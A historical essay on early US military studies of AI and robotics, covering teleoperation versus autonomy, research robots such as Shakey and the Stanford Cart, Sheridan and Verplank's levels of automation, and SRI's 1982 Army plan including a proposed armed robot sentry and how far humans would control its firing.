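# Early military assessments of artificial intelligence and robotics, and the role of human operators

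## What did "remote-controlled" and "autonomous" mean to defence planners of the time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as recognising an object or planning a route. In the United States, the military paid for much of the early work. During the 1970s and 1980s, the armed forces and their advisers also commissioned studies of what AI and robots could do in war, from clearing mines and loading ammunition to scouting rivers and standing sentry. Some of these studies proposed machines that would find and attack targets on their own, but many of the vehicles engineers later built still had a person controlling them from a distance. Part of the reason was that computers in 1980 could interpret very little of a camera image. The word "autonomous" has caused some of the confusion about this.

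### Steering, identifying and firing

The clearest definitions come from just after the period. *UGV History 101* (Gage, 1995) surveys about three decades of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) and sorts them by who or what determines the vehicle's path. In teleoperation, a human operator outside the vehicle steers it by sending commands, usually while watching images it sends back. An autonomous vehicle determines its own course using onboard sensors and computers. Supervisory control covers the many schemes in between, in which the operator and the onboard sensors both contribute to the path.

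A Mars rover is a good example of supervisory control, which lies between manual and fully automatic control. Radio signals take so long to travel between planets that nobody on Earth can steer a rover from moment to moment, so the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's centre for robotic spacecraft, developed a scheme called Computer Aided Remote Driving. The operator marks a path on stereo pictures sent by the rover, as far ahead as looks safe, and the rover follows it by dead reckoning before sending new pictures. The operator therefore chooses the route but leaves the steering to the rover. According to Gage, a typical move covers about 20 metres and takes about 30 minutes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) divides the range from manual to fully automatic control into ten levels.

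All of this concerns driving, but a weapon also requires two other decisions. The first is what a detected object is, and in particular whether it is hostile, which soldiers call target identification. The second is whether to fire. Designers can assign each of these tasks to a person or a machine independently of the others. A cruise missile steers itself over a long distance to a target that people chose before launch. An operator can also drive a vehicle by joystick and decide whether to fire, while an onboard program marks likely tanks on the screen.

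Planners often used one word for all three decisions. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that launched a large AI programme at the Pentagon's research agency, looked beyond guided missiles and remotely piloted vehicles (aircraft without a crew that a person flies from elsewhere) to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. That phrase does not specify who would give the order to fire. Brown, Fowler and colleagues (1982), in *R&D Plan for Army Applications of AI/Robotics*, a study from the Californian research institute SRI International, likewise expected military systems to progress along a single path from remote control through "semi-autonomy" to full autonomy. In its engineering plans, however, the same team treated the mobile carrier, the module for telling friend from foe and the sentry's weapons as separate building blocks.

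The difference between remote-controlled and autonomous systems mattered to officers. DARPA acknowledged that commanders were particularly concerned about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to hostilities, when rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may use force, can change quickly. Their concern was about firing, so better road-following would not address it.

### AI around 1980

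Most working robots of the time were factory arms. In *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Gevarter (1982) reported 3,255 industrial robots in the United States at the end of 1979, not counting the simplest types. He described most industrial robots as fixed in place or riding on rails and conveyors. Very few had sensors. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a paint-spraying robot could coat only objects moving along a precisely known path, whereas a person with a spray gun could follow a swinging part.

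What gave planners more hope was a kind of software called the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist. Each rule states how likely a conclusion is if certain evidence holds. Here is an invented set of two:

- Rule A: if a vehicle runs on tracks and has a turret with a long gun, it is a tank (90 per cent certain).
- Rule B: if it is a tank, and it comes from the enemy's side of the river, and no friendly unit has reported crossing, it is hostile (80 per cent certain).

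If an officer wants to know whether a vehicle is hostile, the program searches for a rule that ends in "hostile" and finds rule B. Rule B depends on whether the vehicle is a tank, so the program turns to rule A, which depends on whether the vehicle has tracks and a turret. No rule supplies those facts, so the program prompts the officer for them. It then returns to rule B and does the same for the river and the friendly units. If every answer satisfies the rules, a simple scheme multiplies the two certainties, 0.9 × 0.8, and the screen shows "hostile, 72 per cent". The program can also list the rules it used, so the officer can check the reasoning.

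If the tank is a friendly one whose radio has failed, every condition still holds and the program still gives an answer of 72 per cent, because nobody wrote a rule about broken radios. The program also depended on the officer to recognise the tracks, because it observed nothing itself.

Brown and colleagues judged that expert systems in medicine, molecular genetics and mineral exploration appeared to perform as well as human experts, within limits. But the method needed at least one acknowledged expert who could explain how the work is done, and a subject with clear boundaries. War meets the second condition poorly, because the enemy has every reason to do something the rule-writers did not foresee.

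DARPA's own plan describes such a case, though it involved a radar with a conventional program. In a recent conflict, one side used a computer-controlled radar to detect and track aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar. The other side's pilots approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four aircraft. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write a correction and send it to the field, which took several days even as a crash effort. DARPA proposed to build more adaptable computers. Its planners conceded that until those existed, leaders would often have to rely solely on their people when something unexpected happened.

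### What a computer could see: Shakey and the Stanford Cart

A computer ought to be able to identify a vehicle's tracks and turret from camera pictures without an officer's help. Two research robots show how far machine vision, the interpretation of camera pictures by computer, had progressed.

SRI developed the robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972 with money from ARPA (now DARPA). *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the main technical reports. Shakey was a wheeled platform with a television camera, an optical range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors, connected by radio to a large stationary computer. The lowest layer of its software held elementary commands such as "roll" and "tilt". The next layer held ready-made skills, such as pushing an object or going to a place, and above that a planning program called STRIPS combined the skills to reach a goal. According to the National Research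 Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), an operator could tell Shakey to push a small block off the top of a larger one. The program would then plan for the robot to find a wedge, push it against the large block as a ramp, roll up and push the small block off.

Shakey's planning was much more advanced than its vision, so SRI's researchers had to simplify its surroundings to suit the camera. They built plain blocks and wedges and painted each surface a uniform red, grey or white. They had first used black for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. They chose floor tiles without visible markings and evenly spaced overhead lights that almost eliminated shadows. Even so, according to the National Research Council, each move of a few metres took about an hour, most of it spent processing images. The SRI team called its first step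 towards general vision "very small indeed". Gage records that people at the time considered Shakey a failure because it never achieved autonomous operation, though it did much to set the research agenda for planning and vision.

The Stanford Cart started as a remote-controlled machine. According to Hans Moravec's *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), mechanical engineers at Stanford University built it under a NASA contract in the early 1960s to study how someone on Earth might drive a rover on the Moon. From 1973 to 1981, Moravec led work to make the Cart navigate on its own, with support from DARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

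*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes what the Cart did at each stop. Its camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart. The program picked out about 30 distinctive spots in the middle picture, mostly places with strong contrast in more than one direction, and searched for them in the other eight. When a camera moves sideways, the distance to a spot is inversely proportional to its shift between two pictures, so each of the 36 possible pairs of pictures gave an estimate of that distance. The program used the distance around which the estimates clustered, so a few false matches had little effect. It then planned a path around everything it had located, drove the Cart forward about a metre, and repeated the process.

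One such move took 10 to 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per move, the speed was four metres an hour, and a 20-metre course with two or three large obstacles took about five hours. A soldier on foot covers the same distance in about 15 seconds.

In the recorded runs, Moravec's program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard shapes about half the time because they had too little detail for it to match. The computer was so slow that, outdoors, shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the program tended to track sharp edges like theirs. Its record of the Cart's position drifted until old obstacles appeared on its map a second time, in the wrong places, and blocked a clear path. Moravec restarted the program, and the Cart ran into a cardboard icosahedron.

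Some of this was due to poor equipment. Moravec later found that modest changes to the program would have cured most of the errors, and he expected his next robot to run at least ten times as fast. Even at ten times the speed, it would cover only 40 metres an hour. By Gage's strict wording, neither Shakey nor the Cart was an autonomous vehicle, because the computing took place elsewhere.

The technology had advanced only a little by 1982, when Brown and colleagues wrote their plan for the Army. Automatic steering could not yet keep a vehicle on a conventional road. Laboratory systems could follow a painted centreline or a sharp road edge at low speed, but they failed easily in bad weather or when they met debris, a bridge or a change of surface. (DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle first demonstrated road-following in 1985.) Brown and colleagues also judged that, when a robot arm's equipment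 was inaccurate or the picture was poor, a person could almost always finish the job faster and with less risk of failure than a computer.

In teleoperation, they wrote, "a person is in the control loop, rather than a computer". In 1982 that loop ran from the camera picture to the motors, and a person was in it because people could control the motors better than computers could. That reason weakens as computers improve. The phrase "human in the loop" now refers to someone who must approve each attack.

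### Who ordered the studies, and what they could settle

DARPA and the individual services ordered studies, and a small circle of outside bodies wrote many of them. SRI produced its plan under contract to the US Army Engineer Topographic Laboratories. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, wrote *Applications of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Risk and Improve Effectiveness* (1983) for the Army, and its Air Force Studies Board prepared *Advanced Robotics for Air Force Operations* for the Air Force Systems Command. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, formed a task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. These advisers usually knew the field already. SRI had built Shakey with ARPA's money. DARPA had requested the Defense Science Board's study while preparing a programme on the same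 subject, though the minutes of the DSB Task Force on Supercomputer Applications record that any recommendations should nevertheless stand on their own merit.

A study could describe possible machines, estimate how far off they were and recommend research priorities, but it could not approve a weapon, commit money or change how the Army fought. Brown and colleagues warned that their examples were neither forecasts nor recommendations to build the items described, and that their views did not carry the Army's approval. The Army War College's *Concepts for Army use of robotic-artificial intelligence in the 21st century* recommended that the Army's Training and Doctrine Command verify and rank the proposed uses, and that the Department of Defense or the Army then have the top two or three pursued. Brown and colleagues found 325 earlier studies since 1976 relevant to possible Army uses, the largest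 group of them on recognising, tracking and engaging targets, but they found no sign that any system was in service.

The surviving public record is also mostly American. Gage notes that Russian research on planetary rovers became accessible to Western engineers only after the Cold War. Governments also classified some of the military work, so a machine's absence from the public studies is weak evidence that nobody built it.

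## What did defence studies of the 1970s expect from AI and robots?

The US armed forces were flying uncrewed aircraft in wartime before most of these studies began. During the Vietnam War, the Air Force sent jet-powered reconnaissance drones over Southeast Asia to photograph places where missiles and gunfire made it dangerous to send a pilot. A transport aircraft carried each drone into the air and released it. The drone then flew mostly along a preprogrammed route, but an operator aboard the transport could steer it by radio when necessary. The services came to call such aircraft remotely piloted vehicles (RPVs). People still chose what to photograph and examined the film afterwards.

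### Westmoreland's automated battlefield

General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968 and then became the Army's chief of staff, expected machines to take over much more than flying. In an October 1969 speech to the Association of the United States Army, reprinted as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield".

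Westmoreland's argument started from the Army's difficulties in Vietnam. Helicopters had made troops mobile and firepower was abundant, but units often could not find the enemy and had to send infantry to search for them. New sensors seemed to offer a solution, and the Army had begun field experiments in mid-1968. Westmoreland reasoned that a commander who always knew where enemy troops were, and could concentrate fire on them at once, would have less need for large ground forces to hold them in place. Data links would carry the sensors' reports, computers would help to evaluate them, and automated fire control would help to aim the weapons. The Army would still need mobile troops to block the enemy's movements or force them to present a better target.

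Westmoreland noted that artillery and aircraft already caused more than two-thirds of enemy casualties in Vietnam. This is good evidence that firepower was important, but weak evidence that computers would soon be able to find targets for it. He also acknowledged the objection that infantry still bore the brunt of the fighting.

Westmoreland looked forward to battlefields "on which we can destroy anything we locate", which leaves out the step of identifying the target. A sensor that detects footsteps on a jungle path can locate a person, but that person may be a farmer. "Automated fire control" could mean that a computer aims the gun, or that it also decides when to shoot. Westmoreland described the whole system as an aid to the commander's decisions, which suggests that he expected an officer to give the order to fire. The Texas Observer (1969), a magazine published in Austin, added "Isn't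 that great? Boy!" after quoting his main predictions.

### SRI's fourteen candidate applications

Researchers who built AI systems had more modest plans. In the spring of 1975, staff at SRI drafted a survey of 14 tasks that AI might take on, chosen partly for their interest to the defence community. The survey survives as a draft computer file dated 3 April, and one entry still has a note that a broader version was to come.

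The researchers scored each application from 1 to 10 in seven columns. They rated its significance to the Department of Defense and to society at large. They rated its difficulty by how ill-defined the task was and how great the technical risk was. They also estimated the time and effort needed to reach a laboratory prototype, where 10 meant a research programme of roughly five to seven years and 1 meant that a prototype already existed. They used the last column to rate their confidence in their own judgement. The table below omits the scores for significance to society and lists the applications in order of military significance.

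| Application | Military significance | Ill-defined | Technical risk | Time | Effort | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management aid for a tactical commander | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Maintenance aids for mechanics | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Tracing features on aerial photographs | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Mineral exploration | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Choosing sensors for maintenance | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
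| Mapping and modelling regions | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Political modelling | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Remotely piloted vehicles | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Analysing aircraft crash records | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Economic and political models | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Manipulators for dangerous tasks | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Seismic analysis | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising ships | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
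| Analysing missile-range film | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Twelve of the 14 applications would give information to a person, usually an analyst, a mechanic or a commander. Only the manipulators and the RPVs would move anything. None of the 14 was a machine that would fire a weapon, whereas SRI's 1982 study for the Army included an armed sentry.

SRI proposed a program to help map-makers, who had to trace every lake, road and forest on aerial photographs by hand. An operator would point at one spot in a lake, and the computer would work out the outline and display it for the operator to correct before accepting it. The commander's aid would keep track of fuel, spare parts, flight schedules and the readiness of aircraft, and would route messages and raise alerts. It had the highest military score in the table, but the researchers gave themselves only 3 for confidence. They were less worried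 about the programming than about the organisational problems of introducing such a system widely.

Ship recognition was the task closest to target identification. On a submarine, one sailor looked through the periscope and called out features such as "two stacks", while another searched pictures for a match. Even experienced sailors knew only a small fraction of the many ship classes by sight. SRI's researchers thought a computer might take over part of the search, but that a fully automatic system working directly from a video image was almost certainly too difficult for a near-term project.

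SRI's staff were also cautious about remotely piloted vehicles (RPVs). AI researchers had worked on steering by cameras and other sensors, so it seemed plausible that they could contribute. But most of the airborne uses were highly classified, and as far as SRI's staff knew, nobody had seriously discussed the undersea ones. They called the problem ill-defined and gave it the highest effort score in the table. Their assessment partly reflects what they were allowed to know, and it is poor evidence of what the Air Force was doing in secret.

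The manipulators looked much easier. People had used remote handling devices for radioactive and toxic materials since at least the 1940s, but existing ones lacked the control techniques of the AI laboratories. SRI proposed combining a fully automatic manipulator with "a supervisory level of human control". SRI had already demonstrated a laboratory prototype, meant to help dismantle highly toxic devices that Congress had banned. The application scored only 3 for military significance because the researchers doubted that the need was widespread within the Department of Defense.

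The researchers judged that aerial photographs, maintenance and mineral exploration were ready for early development. They might have done the work themselves, and they had chosen the 14 applications partly according to what interested SRI's staff. Even so, they advised against pursuing three applications for the time being: missile-range film, ship recognition and RPV control, which was the nearest thing on the list to a robot weapon.

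Other engineers wanted to remove the operator from remote handling altogether. *Study and Development of Techniques for Automatic Control of Remote Manipulators* (1976) presents a conceptual design for a manipulator that would do simple jobs in partly unknown surroundings without human help. The control system would plan backwards from the goal, monitor conditions during the work and update its model of the surroundings.

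### Why Sheridan and Verplank kept the operator

The Navy was interested in remote handling because much of its work was at depths dangerous to divers. The Naval Undersea Center had been developing remote manipulators since 1965, and the Naval Ocean Systems Center later worked on one for a free-swimming submersible. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, paid Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how operators and computers should share such work. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report reviews the vehicles, the tasks, the control equipment and what researchers knew about human performance.

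The MIT group thought that divers were reaching their limits in depth and skill, and that going further put their lives at risk. A crewed submersible needs a pressure hull and life support, which make it far more expensive than the same vehicle under remote control. Television cameras could already work in dimmer light than the human eye can. But teleoperators' arms were slower and clumsier than human hands, muddy water blocked the view, and signals arrived late or distorted.

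A cable makes it easier for a ship to communicate with an undersea vehicle, but it also limits where the vehicle can go. According to Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, uncrewed submersibles without a cable could only follow simple preprogrammed courses or home in on a target. He proposed having a computer draw the vehicle's predicted movement over the slow video or sonar picture, so that an operator could steer manually without waiting for each new image. In simulations, operators using this display kept good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

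For handling objects, the MIT laboratory gave the computer more to do. T. L. Brooks, a student there, was developing a system called SUPERMAN, in which an operator could teach a mechanical arm a job and then have the computer repeat it. Taking a nut off a bolt went like this:

1. The operator places the gripper on the nut and records the position.
2. The arm grips the nut, turns it half a revolution and pulls.
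3. If the arm feels strong resistance, the nut is still on the thread. The arm moves back, lets go and repeats the turn.
4. If it feels little resistance, the nut is free, and the program ends or continues with a second routine that drops the nut in a box.

The operator chose which nut to remove and whether to remove it at all, and could interrupt at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The computer determined how many turns the nut needed, but its program did not test whether removing the nut was a good idea.

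The MIT group recommended adding "modest computer aiding" to teleoperators and leaving people in charge of at least the higher-level planning and decisions. Their main reason was that engineers had neither the machines nor the understanding to build intelligent, fully autonomous robots, though such robots might appeal for jobs that come up only once. Unreliable equipment is also very costly under water, which favoured cautious design. The group expected computers to take over some human functions in the long run, but thought this would place greater demands on the remaining human functions and make good communication between people and computers more important.

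That expectation has a drawback for safety. Participants in a 1983 National Research Council workshop chaired by Sheridan concluded that supervisory control reduces manual work but still depends on human decisions. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe such a system in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* as "vulnerable to error in that decision making". The participants also admitted that they knew little about how to divide work between people and computers, or how errors arise between them.

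### Ten levels of automation, applied to one decision to fire

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the scale to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

The table uses the later wording from Cummings (2014), *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, and applies each level to an invented case. In this case, an air-defence radar has detected an aircraft approaching a missile battery, and a person or a machine must decide whether to fire.

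| Level | Division of work | At the missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action without help. | The officer studies the radar picture, makes a decision and fires or holds fire. |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options. | The screen lists firing, sending a radio warning, tracking the aircraft and doing nothing. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few. | The screen shows only firing and sending a warning. |
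| 4 | The computer suggests one option. | The screen recommends firing, and the officer can ignore it. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. | The computer fires only after the officer presses "approve". |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto its choice. | The computer counts down 20 seconds and fires unless the officer stops it. |
| 7 | The computer acts and then always informs the person. | The computer fires and reports the shot. |
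| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked. | The computer fires, and the officer learns of it only by asking. |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person. | The computer fires and may or may not report the shot. |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person. | The computer fires or holds fire whatever the officer does. |

The 1978 version differed slightly at its lowest levels, where, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the person did the whole job until the computer carried out the decision. In the example, the officer would choose to fire and the computer would launch the missile.

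The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most here. If the officer is busy with another aircraft and does not respond, the missile stays on its launcher at level 5 but launches after 20 seconds at level 6. In today's terms, level 5 keeps a human in the loop, while level 6 puts a human on the loop, able to watch and stop an attack. From level 7 upwards nobody can stop that shot, although at level 7 an officer who learns of it may be able to switch the battery off before the next one.

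A level describes only one decision, and the officer's approval may depend on work that the computer has already done. For example, the battery might fire at level 5 after the computer, by itself, has labelled an airliner "hostile". The officer has the final say over the missile, but has no good reason to refuse if the label on the screen is the only information available. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* covers a refinement, published by Sheridan and two colleagues in 2000, that separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With this version, a designer can see that the battery's analysis is almost fully automated, while the choice to fire is much less so.

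*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also criticises the scale for assuming that more automation must mean less human control. A computer that tracks 50 aircraft and shows the officer why it considers one of them hostile adds a good deal of automation, but it may give the officer more control than a bare radar screen would. The criticism is fair if engineers use the scale as a design guide. In his textbook, Sheridan denies that he and Verplank ever intended that use. Cummings likewise writes that such levels were never meant as rigid design criteria, though they gave engineers a language for discussing their choices. The scale can describe who has authority over a shot, but it contains no rule for deciding who should have it. The 1978 study was also about underwater work, where a mistake usually meant damaged equipment or a failed recovery.

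### NASA's advisers and the problem of distance

Civilian advisers reached a similar view about how to divide the work. Between June 1977 and December 1978, a group under the astronomer Carl Sagan studied what machine intelligence could do for NASA. Its members included the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, Sheridan, and Peter Hart, who directed SRI's AI centre, so its agreement with the military studies partly reflects an overlap in people. In its NASA report, *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), the group projected that spacecraft would take over a growing number of elementary functions and leave high-level decisions to humans. It also judged NASA to be 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science.

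The group had a stronger reason than the Navy's advisers for letting machines act alone, because signals take so long to reach distant spacecraft. Teleoperation is easy when a signal takes no more than about a tenth of a second to travel, as it can between the ground and a nearby orbit. The delay to Mars is too long for people on Earth to steer a rover directly. In the outer solar system it ranges from tens of minutes to many hours, so instructions may arrive too late to save a spacecraft in trouble. Because of the delay, the Viking landers had to control their own angle, parachutes and braking rockets as they came down on Mars in 1976.

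Viking's engineers chose the planet and the task in advance, and the lander did not have to tell people apart on the way down. An officer beside a missile battery can give an order without the radio delay between Earth and Mars. The nearest military equivalent to that delay is an attack that arrives too quickly for the officer to respond.

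## What did the US Army's studies of 1982 and 1983 recommend, and what was left to soldiers?

In the early 1980s the US Army was preparing for a possible war in West Germany against Soviet forces that outnumbered it in many respects. The Soviet Union was building about 3,000 tanks a year, and its commanders planned to attack in successive waves, replacing exhausted units with fresh ones so that the defenders would have no time to recover. The Army could not match these numbers and wanted machines that would make each soldier more effective. In 1981 it commissioned a study of what AI and robotics could do in combat and combat support, according to Leighty and Lane's *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*. Brown and colleagues at SRI delivered the resulting plan in May 1982.

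### How SRI arrived at 100 concepts

Combat support means operational help to fighting units, such as building bridges, laying mines and relaying messages. The SRI team left out factories and most supply and medical work. For the rest, it examined the enemy threat, the Army's units, their equipment, their functions, the battlefield environment and the soldiers themselves. Under each of these six headings, the team listed problems and proposed machines that might ease them. For instance, soldiers in full protective clothing cannot do heavy work for long, so the team proposed a robot to lift and carry for them after a chemical attack.

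Many of the Army's own formal analyses of future needs were unfinished at the time, so SRI had to rely on informal discussions and other recent studies. SRI's staff acknowledged that the list of needs therefore rests largely on their judgement.

The team ended up with 100 concepts in ten categories. The largest category, support systems, had 23 concepts, including a smoke-laying vehicle and a robot porter. The weapons category had six: three armed sentries, a small armed vehicle that would accompany a tank, a grenade that would drive itself to a chosen point, and an explosive charge that would seek out tanks.

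Machines in other categories would also fire weapons. A robotic "point man", which SRI classed as a support system, would move ahead of an infantry squad and shoot back briefly if the enemy fired at it. A reconnaissance robot would operate behind enemy lines and could shoot at suspected positions to make the enemy reveal itself. Another concept, a fire-control program, would choose targets for weapons, including those of individual soldiers, who would still pull the trigger themselves.

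Brown and colleagues took two approaches to the role of people. One was to "progressively design the human out of the equipment", at least where human error kept causing failures or the job constantly put lives at risk. The other was to make machines easier to use, so that soldiers could concentrate on the parts of a task that people do best. For guard duty, the first approach would suggest a robot sentry, and the second a better display for the person on watch. The team gave no general rule for choosing between them.

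### Ten examples and when work could begin

SRI's team then worked out one example from each category in detail. They chose examples that represented the technology well and favoured those further from development, because they wanted to find out what research the Army would need. The table shows how Brown and colleagues divided the work and the earliest year they thought development could start.

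| Example | What the machine would do | What soldiers would still do | Full version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division Commander's Quick Data-Access System | Answer spoken questions from Army databases | Ask the questions and act on the answers | 1985 | 1985 |
| Brigade Mission Planning Aid | Propose plans and follow their progress | Supply information and choose a plan | 1990 | 1985 |
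| Mine Clearer | Find mines, avoid or destroy them, and mark a lane | Decide to cross and start the machine | 1990 | 1984 |
| Emergency Repair and Maintenance Advisor | Diagnose a fault and explain the repair | Carry out the repair | 1992 | 1990 |
| Interrogation Support System | Check a prisoner's answers and suggest questions | Question the prisoner | 1995 | No date |
| Tank Ammunition Handler | Unpack shells and pass them into the tank | Choose the shells and put them in the racks | 1996 | 1984 |
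| Tactical Threat Projection System | Predict the enemy's likely moves | Supply information and decide how to respond | 1998 | No date |
| Safe Return Controller | Fly an aircraft home if the pilot is disabled | Cancel it if the pilot is well | 1998 | No date |
| Light Fighting Sentry | Watch an area, give warning and shoot | Position it, instruct it and override it | 2000 | 1993 |
| River Reconnaissance System | Survey a river's banks and bed | Carry it to the river and set its task | 2000 | 1990 |

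Development here meant engineering a system for the Army once the necessary research was complete. Development of only four of the ten full versions could start within ten years, and two had to wait until 2000.

The team also asked what the Army could begin at once, with little or no new research, and found simpler versions of four examples. The Mine Clearer could start as a remote-controlled vehicle, and the Tank Ammunition Handler could have one arm instead of three. The planning aid could begin as a database lookup tool, and the commander's data-access system could use existing equipment that recognised words spoken one at a time. Most of these simplifications left more work to people. An operator would steer the Mine Clearer, the tank's crew would have to unpack the shells, and staff officers would have to think of the plans.

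Rearming a tank took all four crew members three to four hours. SRI expected the full Tank Ammunition Handler, with three robot arms, to cut that to about an hour, with one soldier inside the tank and the others free to rest or do maintenance. The difficult part was a flexible arm that could reach down through the hatch and around the equipment inside. It alone accounted for the late date of 1996.

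To arrive at such dates, the team broke each design into capabilities that nobody yet had, which produced 97 research topics, from touch sensors to route planning. For each topic, they estimated a completion date, the working years required, the cost and the chance of failure. The data-access system depended on only eight topics and the River Reconnaissance System on 36. Many topics served several examples, so the team argued that the research would be worth paying for even if the Army never built the examples. They repeated the point for an engineering audience in *Applications Of Artificial Intelligence/Robotics* (Brown, Fowler and colleagues, 1983), which described the number of key technologies as relatively small.

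Military value was harder to estimate. The team first ranked the ten categories by their contribution to combat effectiveness, which put weapons, and therefore the Light Fighting Sentry, at the top. People with different military and technical backgrounds then gave each example points for 11 kinds of benefit, such as fewer casualties, and the Mine Clearer came first. The sentry led again when the team combined the two rankings, but this depended on counting the value of weapons in general as well as the sentry's own merits. Brown and colleagues warned that the combined ranking was only approximate.

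Equipping 24 divisions with sentries and running them for ten years would cost an estimated $7.5 billion in 1983 dollars, compared with $61 million for the Mine Clearer. The sentries' total is higher because there would be 10,200 of them and only 44 mine clearers. Each sentry would cost less, at $465,000 with training and spare parts, compared with $733,000 for each mine clearer. Neither total includes the earlier research.

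The team rated the sentry "high risk" and the Mine Clearer "low risk". These ratings covered the chance that a project would fail, run late, cost too much or lose its purpose, but not the danger that a machine would shoot the wrong person.

### The Light Fighting Sentry

The sentry was to be a walking machine slightly smaller than a person, weighing no more than about 250 pounds (113 kilograms). SRI chose legs so that the sentry could use narrow trails and enter buildings. It would carry a rifle, a 40-millimetre grenade launcher and a telescoping mast with video cameras and range finders, so that it could look over cover while its body stayed hidden. Its sensors were to detect enemy troops up to 500 metres away, and its power supply would last 24 hours of quiet watching. Each mechanised infantry squad would get one. The driver of the squad's armoured vehicle would be its main operator and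 receive its reports on a screen in the vehicle.

A soldier would first lead the sentry to its post and to one or more alternative posts, and the machine would record the path. At the post, the soldier would look at the camera picture on a built-in screen, outline a stretch of road and tell the sentry what to report. The soldier could also tell it what to shoot at. SRI's two sample instructions were "moving troops" and "any moving object".

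From then on, the program would repeat this cycle:

1. Check for new objects that it has not identified.
2. Decide which to examine first, according to how dangerous each might be, how long it has gone unidentified and what it seems to be.
3. Point the sensors at the most urgent ones and try to identify them.
4. React if the evidence calls for it.
5. Store what it has learned and start again.

Reacting could mean sending a warning, moving to another post or opening fire. Brown and colleagues suggested that the program could use the same or similar criteria for firing as for alerting someone. This is hard to defend, because a false alarm wakes a tired squad, while a mistaken shot may kill one of its members. A sensible sentry would give a warning on weak evidence but would need strong evidence to fire.

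Target identification, which the military calls IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), was therefore essential. SRI proposed a module that would combine clues such as an object's appearance, heat, radio signals and any spoken password with what the object was doing and the situation around it. Its output could be a yes or no, or a probability.

Suppose three American soldiers return from a patrol at night along the road the sentry is watching. They are late, they are coming from the enemy's side and their radio is broken. Their heat shows that they are people, their movement matches the order about "moving troops", and their direction suggests that they are hostile. More sensors would help only if one of the sensors could distinguish them from an enemy patrol. A spoken password might distinguish them, if the soldiers knew they were close enough to the sentry to need it.

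The design sorts people into friends and foes. It has no separate category for civilians or for soldiers trying to surrender, although both may be moving along a road in wartime. The design is a sketch, and this gap does not show that SRI's team regarded such people as targets.

The plan's one important sentence on who would authorise a shot makes any engagement subject to "a command override form of supervision prior to weapon firing". This most naturally means that the sentry would prepare to fire and a person could stop it, which is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with the operator on the loop. It could also mean that the sentry had to wait for an order, which would put the operator in the loop.

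As at the missile battery, the difference would matter most if the operator did not respond. The driver might be asleep, wounded or busy moving the vehicle when the patrol returned. The plan does not specify how long the driver would have to respond or what the sentry should do if the radio link failed. These omissions are not evidence of a policy either way.

The design did include other means of control. A soldier could instruct the sentry to observe without shooting, and friendly troops could disable it. The sentry would also record its observations and decisions, which would have helped investigators after a mistaken shooting.

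The simpler version shows more clearly why a person was included. It would stay where soldiers put it, and an operator would control it from a distance. Brown and colleagues wrote that its weapons could be under remote control "until IFF components become available". A person would fire them because a computer could not yet tell friends from enemies, and that reason would disappear once the identification equipment worked. Human supervision would remain in the later version, but as an override.

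SRI expected that date to be a long way off. The team estimated that enabling the sentry to recognise objects in general and tell friend from foe would take 500 working years of research, cost $72 million and end in 2000. No other topic among the 97 had a higher estimate. The team estimated 100 working years for teaching the machine to walk over rough ground, but thought that work more likely to fail.

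### Why the Mine Clearer could start sooner

The Mine Clearer also had to find and destroy dangerous objects, but its targets were easier to identify. SRI estimated that developing the ability to recognise mines would take 50 working years, a tenth of the figure for the sentry, and that researchers could finish by 1988.

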